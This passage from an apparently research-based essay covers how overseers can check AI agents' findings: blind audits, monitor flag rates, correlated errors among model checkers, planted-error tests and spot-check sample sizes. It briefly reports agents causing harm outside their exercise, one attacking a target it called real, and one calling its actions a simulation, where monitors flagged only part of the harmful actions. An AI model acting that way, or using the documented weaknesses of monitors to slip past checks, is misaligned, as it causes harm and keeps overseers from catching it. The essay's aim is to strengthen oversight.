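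Arslan then deleted the clause "Suspected origin: step *N*" from each report and changed nothing else.

| Agents' model | Had an agent named the true origin? | Auditor correct with the clause | Auditor correct without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% | +41.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% | −14.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% | +26.7 |
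| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% | −9.0 |

Arslan calculated the changes before rounding, and their confidence intervals all exclude zero. Deleting the clause helped the auditor when the agents were wrong but hurt it when one of them was right. It did not recover everything the reports had lost, since 45.2 percent is still well below the 60.3 percent the auditor achieved with the raw documentation.

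Arslan had collected the data for the two conditions two days apart, so a change in the auditor model could have caused the difference. Running both again in a single shuffled batch gave nearly the same results. The auditor also declined fewer cases without the clause, so skipping hard cases can't explain its better score.

Stronger auditors had the same weakness. Arslan repeated the test with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, using about 200 runs in each group. Where the GPT-4.1 mini agents were all wrong, deleting the clause raised GPT-5's accuracy from 5.0 to 28.1 percent and Sonnet 5's from 13.5 to 52.5 percent. Where the Claude Haiku agents were all wrong, it raised GPT-5's accuracy from 16.0 to 24.5 percent and Sonnet 5's from 46.0 to 76.5 percent.

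The auditor also repeated false alarms. Arslan gave it runs without a defect and told it that there might be nothing to find. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent company in 34.4 percent of the GPT-4.1 mini runs and 62.6 percent of the Claude Haiku runs. When no agent had raised an alarm, it made no accusation in any of 7,996 runs. Arslan takes this as a sign that the auditor produces almost no findings of its own and mostly relays what the agents report. But these runs had no defect, so they do not show whether the auditor would find a real one that every agent had missed.

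### How often the agents have to be wrong

Whether deleting the clause improves accuracy overall depends on how often the agents are wrong. Let *w* be the share of runs in which no agent named the true origin. For the GPT-4.1 mini runs, the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, is

Δ = 41.2*w* − 14.7(1 − *w*).

It is zero when *w* = 14.7 / (41.2 + 14.7), or about 26 percent. If the agents are wrong more often than that, the auditor does better without their suggestions.

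This helps to explain Arslan's remark that the effect across all runs is small "by construction" because the effects in the two groups have opposite signs. They cancel only if *w* is near the break-even point, as it happened to be for the Claude Haiku agents. These agents had failed to name the true origin in about 27 percent of runs, and their break-even share was about 25 percent. The formula gives a predicted gain of less than one point, and overall accuracy rose from 63.2 to 63.5 percent.

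For GPT-4.1 mini, *w* was 59.5 percent, so the formula predicts a gain of nearly 19 points. Arslan reports an overall rise from 26.0 to 35.5 percent, about half the predicted gain but not negligible. These overall figures do not match the weighted averages of the table's groups, which would be about 31 and 49 percent. The reported figures probably cover a somewhat different set of runs, so the size of the overall gain is uncertain.

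The break-even point also varies with the auditor and the material. When an agent built on GPT-4.1 mini was right, deleting the clause lowered the two stronger auditors' accuracy by 30.0 and 17.5 points, so their break-even shares are somewhere between 31 and 56 percent. In a second simulation, based on a chain of software vendors that build, test and release a program, deleting the clause raised accuracy by 47.7 and 61.1 points where the agents were wrong. Where an agent was right, the changes of −1.7 and +4.0 points were not distinguishable from zero. Arslan suggests that the software reports contained enough other evidence for the auditor to find the defect without the clause. An organization therefore can't adopt the 26 percent figure as its own, but it could estimate one from past cases with known answers.

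The break-even calculation assumes that the overseer accepts whatever single answer the auditor gives. An overseer who also keeps the agents' suggestions can compare them with the auditor's blind answer. In Arslan's figures for GPT-4.1 mini, removing the clause from the reports made agreement much rarer but far more informative. With the clause, the auditor named a step that some agent had suspected in about 95 percent of runs, and it was right in only about 30 percent of those. Without the clause, it named a suspected step in about 26 percent of runs and was right in about 88 percent of those. The overseer would still have to investigate the other three quarters of the runs, which is a heavy burden, though more accurate agents would leave fewer to investigate.

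### When the agent's words are the evidence

Hiding the agent's account can also remove the only sign of harm. Anthropic's monitor would have flagged the research model's incident, but probably only because the model noticed and described the harm it had caused. It flagged none of the user turns, tool calls or tool results. Anthropic suggests that the harm may be hard to recognize from the rest of the transcript. For example, a login to a neighboring machine can look the same whether the machine belongs to the exercise or to a stranger. The monitor flagged about half of the actions during the attack in the Opus 4.7 incident, where the model had openly described its target as real.

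Hiding the agent's conclusion also helps little if the checker cannot interpret the remaining evidence. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, hiding everything the agents had written raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 for three judges and lowered it by 0.03 to 0.05 for the other two. All five still performed poorly.

The evidence must also include the place where an error would appear. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply could not detect these faults, because it received the same text as for the correct runs. It flagged between 34 and 76 percent of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the correct runs just as often. When the same model had to check each step, it flagged every fault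 of these types and none of 100 correct runs.

To expose this kind of illusion, Mohammadi subtracts the flag rate on the correct originals from the flag rate on the faulty copies. The difference was zero for the judge that saw only the reply. The same subtraction would show how much of the rise from 1 to 50 percent in Anthropic's test came from better detection and how much came from the monitor flagging more of everything.

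### Running a blind check

To check the agent's interpretation of the TLS results, the overseer decides which material to show the colleague immediately and which to show later.

| Show from the start | Withhold until the colleague has answered |
|---|---|
| The question and the rules for answering it | The agent's answer |
| The full output, with the command, client and time | The agent's summary and reasoning |
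| All the cases, or a sample that the overseer chose | The agent's selection of important evidence |
| Documentation from the maker or owner of the system | Labels that the agent wrote, such as file names and comments |

The question given to the checker should not contain an answer. "What did this server do when the client offered TLS 1.0?" is better than "Why does this server still accept TLS 1.0?" In an early version of Arslan's test on runs without a defect, the prompt wrongly told the auditor that somebody had introduced a defect. Even where all the agents had stayed silent, the auditor accepted the claim in 62.3 percent of the GPT-4.1 mini runs and 83.3 percent of the Claude Haiku runs. When there was a defect in the GPT-4.1 mini runs, the auditor located it in 26.0 percent of runs if the prompt asserted that it existed and in 38.2 percent if the prompt left the matter open.

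Removing the agent's final answer may not be enough, because its conclusions can appear elsewhere. In nearly a third of the Claude Haiku runs where no agent had formally suspected the true origin, the free text of a report still named the right step or the company responsible. An agent can also write a script that prints "accepts TLS 1.0" whenever a server replies. A program that strips out the agent's reasoning will leave that line in the transcript because it is a tool result, so the checker needs the server's reply itself.

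The choice of cases can also reveal the agent's conclusion. If the overseer sends only outputs from the 160 servers that the agent listed as accepting an old version, the colleague will soon guess what they have in common. The overseer would do better to mix them, in random order, with outputs from a similar number of servers on the other list, and to add some from test servers whose settings the overseer knows. The colleague's mistakes on the test servers give a rough miss rate and false alarm rate.

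The checker can be a person or a model in a new conversation. For each case, the checker records either an answer and the line of output that supports it, or "cannot tell". Some evidence makes sense only in sequence. For instance, the research model found that a request that had worked earlier now failed, which nobody could see from either result alone. When the order matters, the checker can first read each result on its own and then read the whole series, still without the agent's comments.

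The overseer reveals the agent's account only after saving these answers. In the survey, the colleague has recorded ten refusals where the agent reported ten acceptances, and the overseer can resolve the disagreement by looking up the alert. The colleague may change an answer after reading the account but should cite the evidence that justifies the change, and the overseer should keep both versions. Otherwise the colleague may defer to the agent at this point, which would defeat the purpose of the earlier precautions.

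At this stage the agent's account is useful mainly for leads. The agent may mention a second attempt that the colleague overlooked, or admit to something that the tool results do not show. A sensible rule is to let the agent's words raise a concern but not dismiss one without evidence that somebody else can check. Under that rule, Mythos 5's talk of a simulation would not have canceled the flags on its actions, and the research model's admission would still have counted. The rule will produce more false alarms than reading either source alone.

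The overseer can leave out the agent's account when the raw evidence is enough to answer the question, as it is for the ten alerts. If the agent may have caused harm outside the systems whose records the overseer holds, or if the reason for an action matters, the checker should see the account, but only after the evidence. A checker comparing the report with the transcript needs the report's claims, but the overseer can turn each claim into a neutral question.

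Showing the checker the agent's conclusion from the start makes sense only when the overseer needs one answer per case, has no time to investigate disagreements, and knows that the agent is wrong less often than the break-even share. Knowing this requires reliable figures on the agent's past errors, and a checker who had already read the agent's conclusions would have undercounted those errors.

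## Combining checks that may fail together or disagree

The overseer of the TLS survey may have two checks on the same finding, such as a scan from separate machines and a colleague's blind reading of the agent's output. The value of having both depends on whether each catches errors the other misses. When they disagree, the overseer has to decide which to believe.

### The chance that both checks miss an error

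Consider only the findings that are wrong, and let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the miss rates of the two checks. Let *X*₁ equal 1 when the first check misses a wrong finding and 0 when it catches it, and let *X*₂ do the same for the second. The product *X*₁*X*₂ equals 1 only when both miss, so its average is the chance of a joint miss. The covariance of *X*₁ and *X*₂ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

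cov = P(both miss) − *m*₁*m*₂.

The correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)) and √(*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)). Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

If each check misses 20 percent of the wrong findings, the first term is 4 percent and the square root is 16 percent. Two independent checks will therefore miss the same 4 percent of wrong findings. This overlap rises to 8 percent at a correlation of 0.25 and to 13.6 percent at 0.6. At a correlation of 1, it is 20 percent, and the second check catches nothing that the first one missed.

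Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply the same formula to pairs of language models. They point out that the share of errors both checks miss cannot exceed the share the better check misses. Two checks that miss 10 and 5 percent of errors will both miss the same 0.5 percent if they are independent, and the same 5 percent at worst.

The share of errors that two checks both miss depends on their individual miss rates as well as the correlation between their misses, so the least correlated check is not always the best one to add. Suppose the first check misses 20 percent of errors. Adding a check that misses 30 percent, with a correlation of 0.1, reduces joint misses to 7.8 percent, while adding one that misses 10 percent, with a correlation of 0.3, reduces them to 5.6 percent.

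### Common-cause failure

A correlation measures how much two checks' misses overlap but does not explain the overlap. The cause is often a fault that both checks share, known as a common-cause failure, as with the shared OpenSSL library. Suppose that a shared fault makes both checks miss 13 of every 100 wrong findings, and that each check independently misses 8 percent of the other 87. Each check then misses 20 percent overall, and both miss 13.6 percent, as they would with a correlation of 0.6.

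A third check with the same weakness would lower the share of errors that all the checks miss from 13.6 to only 13.0 percent, and adding more checks like it would never bring that share below 13 percent. If the three checks were fully independent, only 0.8 percent of errors would get past all three.

Redundant hardware can fail from a common cause. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. They note that hardware designers look for such causes and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on redundancy alone.

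### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson asked whether software had the same problem. In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program separately, the versions run together, and the majority decides the output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the assumption that the versions fail independently.

Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system in an experiment published in 1986. The program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

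The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 percent of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected if the programs had failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Others, when testing whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered the case where the angle is zero but forgot 180 degrees. The students had been told not to discuss the work, and the common faults found in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers'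 knowledge of mathematics, not the specification.

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the result, arguing that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults and that their own experiments had found few identical ones. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test independence. They found no evidence that the critics' experiments had tested it. A later NASA-led study, which had one of the critics on its team and used a development method close to theirs, tested independence and also rejected it.

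Voting did reduce failures, and the reply did not claim otherwise. On average, a single program failed in about 700 cases per million, and a group of three that voted failed in about 40. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed in only about one case per million, given their individual failure rates. Nearly two decades later, Cai, Lyu (who had been one of the critics) and Vouk still described the correlation of faults as debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

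*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, against about 115 expected. Many programs made the same mistake of computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Changing the agent or the language did not reliably prevent this mistake.

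Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the original average, and voting easily corrects a failure that occurs in only one program. When two of the three programs shared the main fault, the group still failed in as many as 419 cases.

### How far language models share errors

An overseer who uses a model as a checker can choose one from a different company than the agent's. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different such models are. They collected the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

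On Helm, the wrong answers matched 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choice. On the other leaderboard, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent. Wrong answers matched more often among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A similar pattern appeared when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

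These percentages describe only which wrong answers two models give when both are wrong, so they are not values of ρ. They still matter to an overseer, because when two checkers give different wrong answers, the overseer can at least see that they disagree.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that corrects for accuracy:

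κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The measure compares how often two models agree, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option, with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A value of 0 means the two models agree no more than independent models would. The researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

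The researchers also had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without giving them the correct answers. The judges favored models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51 percent correct against 41.

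Shared errors greatly reduce the value of a panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. As the panel grows, the number approaches 1/ρ, so even a hundred judges with this correlation would be worth fewer than three votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independence predicted about 0.02 percent. *SynthAVE* applied the formula to 21 judge configurations that checked product labels and arrived at about 2.6 votes (*SynthAVE*, 2026).

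By the same measure, Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. That comparison favors people, because the "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 human readers.

### Shared errors that leave no contradiction

Gorbett and colleagues also distinguish shared errors that look like correct agreement from those an overseer can detect without knowing the truth. They gave 15 models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims has contradicted itself. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error, and an overseer can tell this without doing the arithmetic.

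Two models can also both accept the false claim and reject the true one, which the researchers call a shared flip. Each model is consistent and the two agree, so their answers look just like correct ones. In the researchers' illustration, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. In six of those pairs, they also both accept the true claim, so the overseer can detect the error. In the other four, they both reject the true claim, and the overseer can't tell their answers from correct ones.

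Once the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, 30 to 78 percent of the shared errors in the models' written answers were visible contradictions, depending on the dataset. An overseer can therefore use contradictions to show that two checkers share errors, but can't rule out shared errors when there are no contradictions.

The researchers also used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. This is because, in the joint-miss formula, much of the overlap came from the product of the two error rates, which changing families does not reduce. Disagreement exposed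 only about 40 percent of the errors made by the more accurate probe in each pair.

### Do these results apply to agents' findings?

Most of this evidence comes from questions with a fixed set of answers. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues measured similarity mainly on multiple-choice questions, Kohli used classification tasks, and Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims. A model that checks an agent's finding may be able to run new commands, and it can make many more kinds of error than picking the wrong option. That could make shared errors less common. But both models may read the same misleading tool result, and Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output than when both judge fixed claims.

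Some evidence comes from more open tasks. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems that required a worked-out answer. Every model failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, compared with the roughly 2 percent predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Any method that selects one of the models' answers, including a vote, must fail on those 17. All the models tested on coding tasks failed on the same 7.9 percent of them.

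*ProbeAgent* (2026) grouped agents' failures into specific types. Nine pairs of agents were closely related because they used either successive versions of a model or the same model in different harnesses. Four of these nine pairs (44 percent) shared at least one type of failure, compared with 26 of the other 181 pairs (14 percent). An unrelated agent may therefore make a better checker, but nine pairs are too few to estimate the difference reliably.

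### Measuring shared misses with planted errors

Since published correlations may not apply, the overseer has to measure how often the checks miss the same errors on the system being checked. Suppose the overseer wants to use two scanning programs to check the TLS survey. The overseer sets up 100 test servers that accept TLS 1.0, adds them to the list of suppliers, and falsely records each one as rejecting it. Each program then separately tests these servers, mixed with others whose entries are correct.

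| | Program B catches the error | Program B misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A catches the error | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Program A misses it | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If the two programs failed independently, they would both miss about four of the errors. They both missed the same eight, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.25. The next step is to look at those eight cases. Suppose the overseer had moved ten of the test servers to new addresses, and all eight joint misses involve those servers. Both programs took the old addresses from the company's supplier list. A third program that used the same list would probably miss most of the eight too. A more current source of addresses could fix both existing programs.

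With 100 planted errors, the estimate is rough. Eight joint misses are compatible with a true rate of about 3.5 to 15 percent. Even with no joint misses, the true rate could be as high as 3 percent.

The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones. Ideally, they are errors the agent itself made when the overseer had it survey the test servers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents flagged 91 percent of explicit tool errors but only 59 percent of wrong values that looked plausible. An overseer who plants only obvious mistakes will measure a miss rate that is too low.

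*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) reports a test of this kind on models used as checkers. The test used six sound sets of evidence about a network's state and four faulty copies of each. The faults were visible in the text, such as an outdated snapshot or a result contradicted by a later one. The researchers removed identifying labels, shuffled the order, and gave every set to two models three times.

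Both models accepted all 24 faulty sets and all six sound ones. The correlation between their errors is undefined because neither model's verdict ever varied, so it is safer to report the joint miss rate, which was 100 percent. Running each model three times would have shown the overseer only that each model's verdicts were consistent.

Planted errors reveal only the causes of failure that somebody thought to plant. If the checkers are models, the overseer can also test them on the real findings by asking each model, in separate conversations, whether a server's output shows that the server accepted TLS 1.0 and whether it shows that the server refused it. If both models answer yes to both questions, the output needs another reader.

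### What reduces shared misses

*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which changing the source of a check's data made the largest difference. Agents proposed operations such as restarting a job or changing a database, and two checks had to approve each one. In many cases the agent had relied on outdated information, and the first check read from the same outdated source. The second check used either the same model or a different one, and read either the same source or an independent one.

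Two different models that read the same source approved 62.9 percent of the unsafe operations. When the second model read the independent source, they approved 22.9 percent. On average, changing the source reduced unsafe approvals by 40.9 percentage points and changing the model reduced them by 11.3.

The experiment's design favored a new source, because the researchers had deliberately made the shared one stale. They also used small models as checkers, and a separate test with financial documents did not reproduce the effect. Reading the independent source instead of the shared one also raised one model's rate of wrongly rejecting safe operations from 12.1 to 26.5 percent.

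A different instrument helps when the original one caused the error. A properly configured scanner can detect servers that the agent's OpenSSL client could not. Another model reading that client's output would still have only failed connections to work from. In Park and Choi's experiment, a simulator that counted sign-ups caught harmful changes that a stronger model had approved after reading the pages. Fixed rules can also catch what models overlook. Zhang and colleagues wrote a simple program to check for their four types of fault. It rejected all 24 faulty sets and accepted the six sound ones, though it would not recognize any other type of fault.

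Changing only the model has a smaller and less predictable effect. It is most likely to help when the first model misinterpreted the evidence, as with the misread alerts, and the new model is more accurate on that kind of material. In Kohli's tests, rewording the prompt or changing the temperature (which controls how much a model's answers vary) made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step slightly increased the correlation.

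### When two checks disagree

When two channels disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which one is wrong. Some safety systems respond to a disagreement without determining which channel is at fault. Knight and Leveson describe the wing-flap controls of the Airbus A310, which ran two separately written programs and disconnected if their outputs differed too much for too long. The crew could still land the plane using backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red when two programs disagreed.

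An overseer can do the same when waiting is safe, for instance by holding back a letter that tells a supplier to upgrade. Before looking for more evidence, the overseer should check that both channels tested the same server at about the same time and used the same definition of acceptance. If the conflict remains, a third channel may help.

The usual rule with three channels is to accept whatever two of them report. The table compares this with other rules, assuming that each check misses 20 percent of wrong findings and contradicts 5 percent of correct ones. The middle column uses the earlier example, in which 13 of every 100 errors have a cause that makes every check miss them. False alarms are independent in every column.

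| The overseer rejects a finding if | Errors missed, independent checks | Errors missed, shared cause | Correct findings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only check contradicts it | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Either of two checks contradicts it | 4% | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| Any of three checks contradicts it | 0.8% | 13.0% | 14.3% |
| At least two of three checks contradict it | 10.4% | 14.6% | 0.7% |

Voting mainly prevents false alarms. It also halves the misses when the checks are independent, but removes only about a quarter of them when the checks' failures share a cause. Which rule to use depends on whether a missed error or a false alarm does more harm. The same consideration applies to the quorum rule that certificate authorities use for domain checks.

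An overseer should not count the agent as one of the three voters. When a finding is wrong, the agent's vote is wrong too, so the vote catches the error only if both of the other channels contradict the finding. If those two checks are independent and each misses 20 percent of errors, 36 percent of errors would survive the vote, compared with 20 percent for a single check alone.

Correlations between pairs of checks are not enough to predict how a vote will perform. Chen proves that they do not determine how often three or more checks fail together. Suppose three checks each miss 20 of 100 errors, and each pair misses eight in common. If all three pairs miss the same eight errors, a majority vote misses eight. If no error is missed by all three checks, each pair misses a different eight, and the vote misses 24, more than any single check. The overseer can tell which case applies by recording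 all three results for each planted error.

Voting also treats unequal evidence as equal. Suppose two clients using OpenSSL's default settings fail to connect to supplier 731 over TLS 1.0, while a third client completes a connection. The vote is two to one for refusal, but the completed connection outweighs both failures because it shows that the supplier accepts TLS 1.0. In one of Kohli's tests, the majority vote of the nine judges was right 77.7 percent of the time, while the best judge was right 84.2 percent of the time. However, the overseer would need known answers to identify that judge.

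When the channels on one side of a disagreement share a component that could explain their result, adding another channel of the same kind helps little. The overseer needs evidence that does not depend on that component, such as the server's configuration or a network recording of what the client offered. If the channels agree on what happened but disagree about what it means, the relevant standard or the supplier is a better source than another scan.

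### What a contradiction is worth

Even one check changes how likely a finding is to be wrong. Let *b* be the base rate of wrong findings, *m* the check's miss rate and *f* its false alarm rate. Bayes' rule gives

P(wrong | contradicted) = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*],

P(wrong | not contradicted) = *bm* / [*bm* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)].

In the survey, 100 of the 2,000 findings (5 percent) are wrong. Suppose a second client contradicts 90 percent of the wrong findings and 5 percent of the correct ones. It then contradicts 90 wrong findings and 95 correct ones, so about 49 percent of the contradicted findings (90 of 185) are wrong. The overseer should investigate these findings but should not simply reverse them. Of the 1,815 findings the client does not contradict, 10 (about 0.6 percent) are wrong.

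The second figure assumes that the client catches the agent's errors as reliably as it catches other errors. If the client used the same library settings as the agent, it would miss far more of the agent's errors.

| Second client | Wrong findings missed | Chance that a contradicted finding is wrong | Chance that an uncontradicted finding is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properly configured | 10 | 49% | 0.6% |
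| Settings corrected for half of the 600 affected servers | 41 | 38% | 2.2% |
| Same settings as the agent | 73 | 22% | 3.9% |

The false alarm rate is 5 percent in every row, so the overseer could not detect the problem by testing the client on correct findings. Testing the client on errors unrelated to the library would not reveal the problem either, because it might miss only 10 percent of those. The overseer would then wrongly use 0.6 percent for every finding the client did not contradict.

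Correlation also limits what another check can add. Suppose the overseer adds a second client with the same miss and false alarm rates as the properly configured one. If the two clients' errors are independent, about 0.06 percent of the findings that neither contradicts are wrong. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, about 0.4 percent are wrong, which is not much better than with one client.

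These averages can hide a group of findings that the check does not test. A second client with the agent's OpenSSL settings would fail to connect to any of the 600 affected servers, so it would agree with the agent every time. The agent was wrong about 70 of them, so each of these findings would still have about a 12 percent chance of being wrong after the check.

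## Choosing which findings people should check

After automated checks, the channels disagree on some findings and agree on others, where they may all be wrong. A person could examine both kinds, but few organizations can afford to have people check all 2,000 lines of a survey. They usually compromise with a spot check, in which people fully check a selected part of the agent's findings. For supplier 731, somebody would connect to the server with a suitable client, interpret the response and compare it with the report.

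### What the spot check is for

An overseer who wants to correct as many errors as possible should have people check the findings most likely to be wrong, such as the 185 that the second client contradicted. About half of those are wrong, but that share doesn't apply to the other 1,815. To estimate the error rate of the whole report, the overseer needs people to check a random sample of findings, most of which will be correct. Neither approach is good at catching a single serious failure. A random tenth of the findings has only a 10 percent chance of including it, and a risk score built from past errors may rank it low if it is unfamiliar.

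| Aim | Findings to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct as many errors as possible | Those most likely to be wrong | Gives no error rate for the rest |
| Estimate the error rate | A random sample of everything | Spends most of the effort on correct findings |
| Catch rare, serious failures | Every finding that could do serious harm if wrong | Works only if the overseer can tell which those are |
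| Discourage careless or false reports | A random sample that the agent cannot predict | Will probably miss an isolated false entry |

One round of checks can serve several of these aims, as long as the overseer records how each finding was chosen.

### How many checks a clean sample needs

Suppose a share *p* of the findings is wrong and a reviewer checks *n* of them at random. Each one is correct with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that the reviewer meets no error at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent or less when

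*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

The formula gives 59 checks for a rate of 5 percent and 299 for a rate of 1 percent. An overseer whose reviewer finds no errors in 299 random checks can therefore be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the findings are wrong. If the rate were 1 percent or more, a sample of that size would contain no errors at most one time in 20.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same bound to work out what a safety test with no failures can establish, and traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule of three approximates the bound by dividing 3 by the number of clean checks.

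The formula holds only if the reviewer recognizes every error. If the reviewer catches only a share *c* of them, *cp* replaces *p*. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors needs 373 clean checks instead of 299 to bound the error rate below 1 percent.

In a small batch, fewer checks are enough, because each one also reduces the number of findings left to check. If *D* of *N* findings are wrong, the chance of meeting none in a sample of *n* is

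C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) again counts the ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For a 95 percent chance of meeting at least one, *n* has to be about

(1 − 0.05^(1/*D*)) × (*N* − (*D* − 1)/2).

Inspectors of animal shipments use the same formula. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* gives the example of 100 salamanders, of which three are infected. With a perfect test, an inspector would need to swab 63, whereas the formula for an unlimited population gives 99.

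| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks, very large batch | Clean checks, batch of 2,000 | Very large batch, reviewer catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 58 | 74 |
| 1% | 299 | 277 | 373 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,553 | 3,744 |

The correction is small for the TLS survey unless the overseer wants to rule out very low error rates. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, two of the 2,000 findings would be wrong, and a reviewer would have to check more than three quarters of the findings to be reasonably sure of coming across at least one of the two.

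### When the first error appears

If random checks of a very large batch find one error, the overseer needs 473 checks, including the one that found the error, to bound the error rate below 1 percent. If they find two, the number rises to 628. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying the reliability of programs trained by reinforcement learning, warns that the number of tests required grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. It recommends adding tests only while the limit still looks attainable.

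Continuing to check findings until the result looks good raises the chance of accepting a bad report. Suppose the true error rate is exactly 1 percent. An overseer who accepts a clean sample of 299, but extends it to 473 after one error, will wrongly accept the report about 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent, because the report has two chances to pass. To avoid this, the overseer can set stricter limits for each stage in advance or use confidence sequences, which are ranges that remain valid however often somebody looks at the results. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents one for cases where people check some of a model's judgments and stop once the estimate is precise enough.

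The reviewer should usually look for the cause of the error before doing the arithmetic. If the reviewer traces the error to a fault that affected many findings, such as one in the agent's OpenSSL library, the overseer should retest all of those findings and then draw a new random sample from the corrected report. The old sample still describes the report as the agent delivered it.

### Estimating a rate

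When errors are common, the overseer will want an estimate and not just an upper bound. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the standard formula. With *d* as the acceptable error, in absolute terms, the sample size for 95 percent confidence is

*n* = 1.96² *N* *p*(1 − *p*) / [(*N* − 1)*d*² + 1.96² *p*(1 − *p*)].

The overseer of the TLS survey needs 372 random checks to estimate a rate of about 5 percent to within 2 percentage points. Stevenson warns readers to distinguish absolute from relative error. Treating the 2 percent as a relative error, meaning 2 percent of 5 percent, would raise the number of checks to 1,978, almost the whole survey.

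The sample also has to come from the whole list, rather than consist of many findings from a few subagents' logs, because one subagent's findings tend to be right or wrong together. Stevenson corrects for this clustering with the design effect, 1 + (*b* − 1)ρ, where *b* is the number of findings checked per group and ρ is the correlation within groups. With 20 findings from each of 15 subagents and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so the 300 checks are equivalent to only about 103 independent ones.

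### Stratified samples

A simple random sample may include very few of the findings that the overseer cares about most. To prevent this, the overseer can divide the findings into groups, called strata, and draw a random sample from each. The overseer can sensibly group an agent's findings by stakes, kind of claim and novelty, where grouping by novelty might mean separating the findings from work that the agent did with unfamiliar software.

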